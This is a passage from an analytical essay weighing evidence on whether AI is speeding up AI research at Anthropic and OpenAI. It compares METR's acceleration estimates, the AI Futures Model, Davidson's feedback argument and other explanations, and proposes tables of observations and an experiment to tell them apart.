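| Gain in research speed per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the update, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

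The February date became later when the team added a second condition, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives AI's gain. A simulation that goes from 1.1 in May to 1.7 in November multiplies that gain by seven in six months, but one that starts from 1.2 multiplies it by only 3.5. The date moved because most simulations that reached 1.7 had been growing faster than the May estimate allows. If the true figure for May was 1.4, the gain has not doubled since. The forecast therefore depends on a growth rate calculated from two uncertain numbers.

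Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from new data if some of the simulations resemble the real process. Climate researchers do something similar when they give less weight to models that overestimate recent warming. But in the AI Futures Model, a large acceleration attributable to AI can come only from AI doing more or better research. If a new training method caused part of the real speed-up and METR credited that part to AI, the filter will select simulations with feedback that is too strong.

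Matching exactly 1.7 also ignores the uncertainty in that figure. Suppose a forecaster had expected an acceleration of 1.3 (a number invented for illustration), with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and treats METR's implied range of 1.2 to 2.4 as a 90% interval. If both uncertainties are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is about 1.4. The surprisingly high measurement is also some evidence that the forecaster was too confident. That is a reason to widen the old forecast before combining it with the new estimate, which would give a figure somewhere between 1.4 and 1.7.

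Lifland and colleagues reached no strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong. They considered different parameter values and changes to its structure. The first possible explanation they list is that the model may underestimate the benefit of coding by AI that is almost an automated coder. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code could already provide most of the benefit that the model attributes only to the full automated coder.

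That would make the model underpredict progress in 2026 but not afterwards, because some of the later speed-up would have arrived early. If the feedback is stronger than the model assumes, both the 2026 speed-up and the later one should come sooner than it predicts. An underprediction for 2026 therefore supports a higher estimate of present progress more clearly than it supports a faster explosion.

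The dates in the table depend less on the feedback than one might expect. Extending the trend in research taste in a straight line, which assumes no further acceleration, still puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. However, the five methods share some inputs, including what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

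*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. We won't learn much from the outcome about who was right. If the AI Futures group's probability were 60% and Mowshowitz's 40%, the arrival of such a system in 2027 would be only 1.5 times as likely under the group's forecast as under Mowshowitz's.

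### Causes other than AI

An acceleration similar to the one Anthropic reported had already appeared in 2024, too early for AI to have caused much of it. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break that year but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and Anthropic did so later.

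This could also explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 with all developers included. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it would already contain OpenAI's acceleration, and later progress would look less exceptional.

If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since its researchers also use agents throughout the day. nostalgebraist sees only one break at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against METR's 80%, because Anthropic may have had better models for internal use and a recent break at OpenAI might not show up yet in such sparse data. METR also thinks other factors influenced the start of Anthropic's acceleration. The main disagreement is about why the pace was still high a year later, and METR's evidence on that is mostly redacted.

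The chart also may not show a bend at all. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it in several ways and found that a jump in level with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump would be a one-off gain, so less of the past year's progress would come from a lasting rise in the growth rate. With only the public models, one could even argue for a jump and no change in slope. Mowshowitz says the unreleased models rule that out, and that including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

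dprkay's preferred explanation is less reassuring than a simple jump. On this account, progress was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently, so it was still accelerating. But dprkay also lists reasons for doubt. METR quoted 11 researchers, and two of them mentioned hiring, which one considered the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

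### Benchmarks, judgement and research output

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A company could therefore double its rate of improvement on AECI while making much slower progress on the parts of research that still need people.

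METR's November tests included some of this harder work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics of extinction probabilities, was not surprised and called for much more research of this kind.

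In the filtered model's median simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If that were true, we would expect at least a few of the AI-designed evaluations to be useful. How strongly these results count against the model's simulations depends on how often the same judges would approve a median researcher's designs. The test still applies directly to one part of the model, whereas a total capability score combines all the parts.

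OpenAI has published more about its own research than Anthropic has. In its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI expected overall progress to rise by less than these counts, because research has many other possible bottlenecks, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

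The newer results vary widely by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Naam used the same company's data to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks imply.

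Spending on agents has grown faster than anyone claims research has. dprkay reads OpenAI's charts as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of agent work a day by 15 August, double the figure five weeks earlier. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day by November. These figures measure inputs, and it is hard to tell from them how much research the company gets in return.

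Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone more than double individual researchers' productivity. The estimated gain in productivity can thus be much smaller than the rise in activity, and the effect on the whole company's progress is smaller still. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) usefully separates agent use, which it tracks as an input, from outputs such as code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Of these measures, the capability index is the most relevant to whether progress has sped up.

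Another approach is to count discoveries that people outside the companies can verify. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026) examines public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. Such records don't depend on benchmark design or on what a company will release. But a burst of mathematical results might show only that people have started using AI for mathematics. The record of new algorithms is more relevant, because in a feedback model, better algorithms are part of what AI must produce. The study came out on 14 August, before most of the period in which METR thinks AI's contribution was large, so extending the same series through 2027 would make a better test.

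METR's researchers have also studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, sorting the improvements by whether people or agents made them. The final training time is easy to measure, and the contest records who contributed what. But the contest can't show whether an improvement would help a model thousands of times larger.

### From a faster pace to a self-sustaining one

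If METR is roughly right, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that part of the forecast has passed a test that it could have failed. Even if AI's share of the acceleration is well below 80%, the reports from both companies make it unlikely that AI contributes nothing. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself is a different question, which Davidson answers in three stages:

$$\text{capability} \rightarrow \text{research labour} \rightarrow \text{research effort} \rightarrow \text{more capability}$$

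The evidence is strongest for the first arrow. A moderate rise in capability has recently produced a large rise in useful research labour, so Davidson now thinks this arrow is much stronger than he used to think. He also updated on the second arrow, because the pace doubled without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against the strictest views of experiments as a bottleneck.

The acceleration measured in 2026 doesn't rule out experiments becoming a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson raised his estimate for the third arrow only a little, because he credits reinforcement learning with only part of the recent speed-up.

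He concludes that automation will come sooner than he thought, but that an explosion afterwards "still could go either way". Without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. METR's current estimate is already in that range. A doubled pace is therefore consistent with both a speed-up that levels off and one that feeds on itself.

The forecast shift from people to AI doing the work also hasn't fully happened. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life". The measured acceleration comes from people working with AI, so forecasters still have to extrapolate to AI systems working alone.

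### Observations that could separate the explanations

dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The next table uses these rates to compare three explanations. The first is that a new training method caused the acceleration, which then continues at its present rate or fades. In the second, AI's help levels off with progress at two to three times its old pace. The third is feedback in which AI's gain keeps multiplying by 3.5 every six months, as it would have done between 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. These are illustrative calculations, not forecasts by any of the people above.

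| Observation | New training method | AI help that levels off | Self-sustaining feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI points gained, November 2026 to May 2027 | 8–15 | 15–23 | 20 |
| AECI points gained, May to November 2027 | 8–15 | 15–23 | 50 |
| AI-attributable acceleration in November 2027 | about 1 | 2–3 | 9.6 |
| Second acceleration at OpenAI, relative to its trend since 2024 | none | up to 2–3 times | continues to rise |
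| Rise in research effort per ECI point, if $r$ is 1 | near 0% | falls below 15% | stays at 15% or more |

During the first six months, feedback predicts a gain within the range for AI help that levels off, so even an excellent set of models by May 2027 would not decide between them. The second six months would. (The 15% in the last row is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress.)

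The filtered AI Futures Model can be tested sooner, because it gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by about February 2027. If none has arrived by then, that outcome will have been about twice as likely under a forecast that gave almost no chance to such an early date. This would count against the filtered model's speed, but not much against models in which feedback has a later threshold.

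An experiment could help show what is causing the acceleration before the totals diverge. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others last year's, then compare how much useful research they produce. If a new training method explains the faster pace, the two groups should make similar progress. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was still growing. Anthropic and OpenAI have the systems to do this, though outsiders would learn little if the companies redacted the results.

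Not observing a 50-point gain would be inconclusive if the benchmarks had become too easy to measure it. A slower pace could also be deliberate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. If companies do so, forecasters will need to know how much those companies cut research and computing power before treating slower progress as evidence against feedback.
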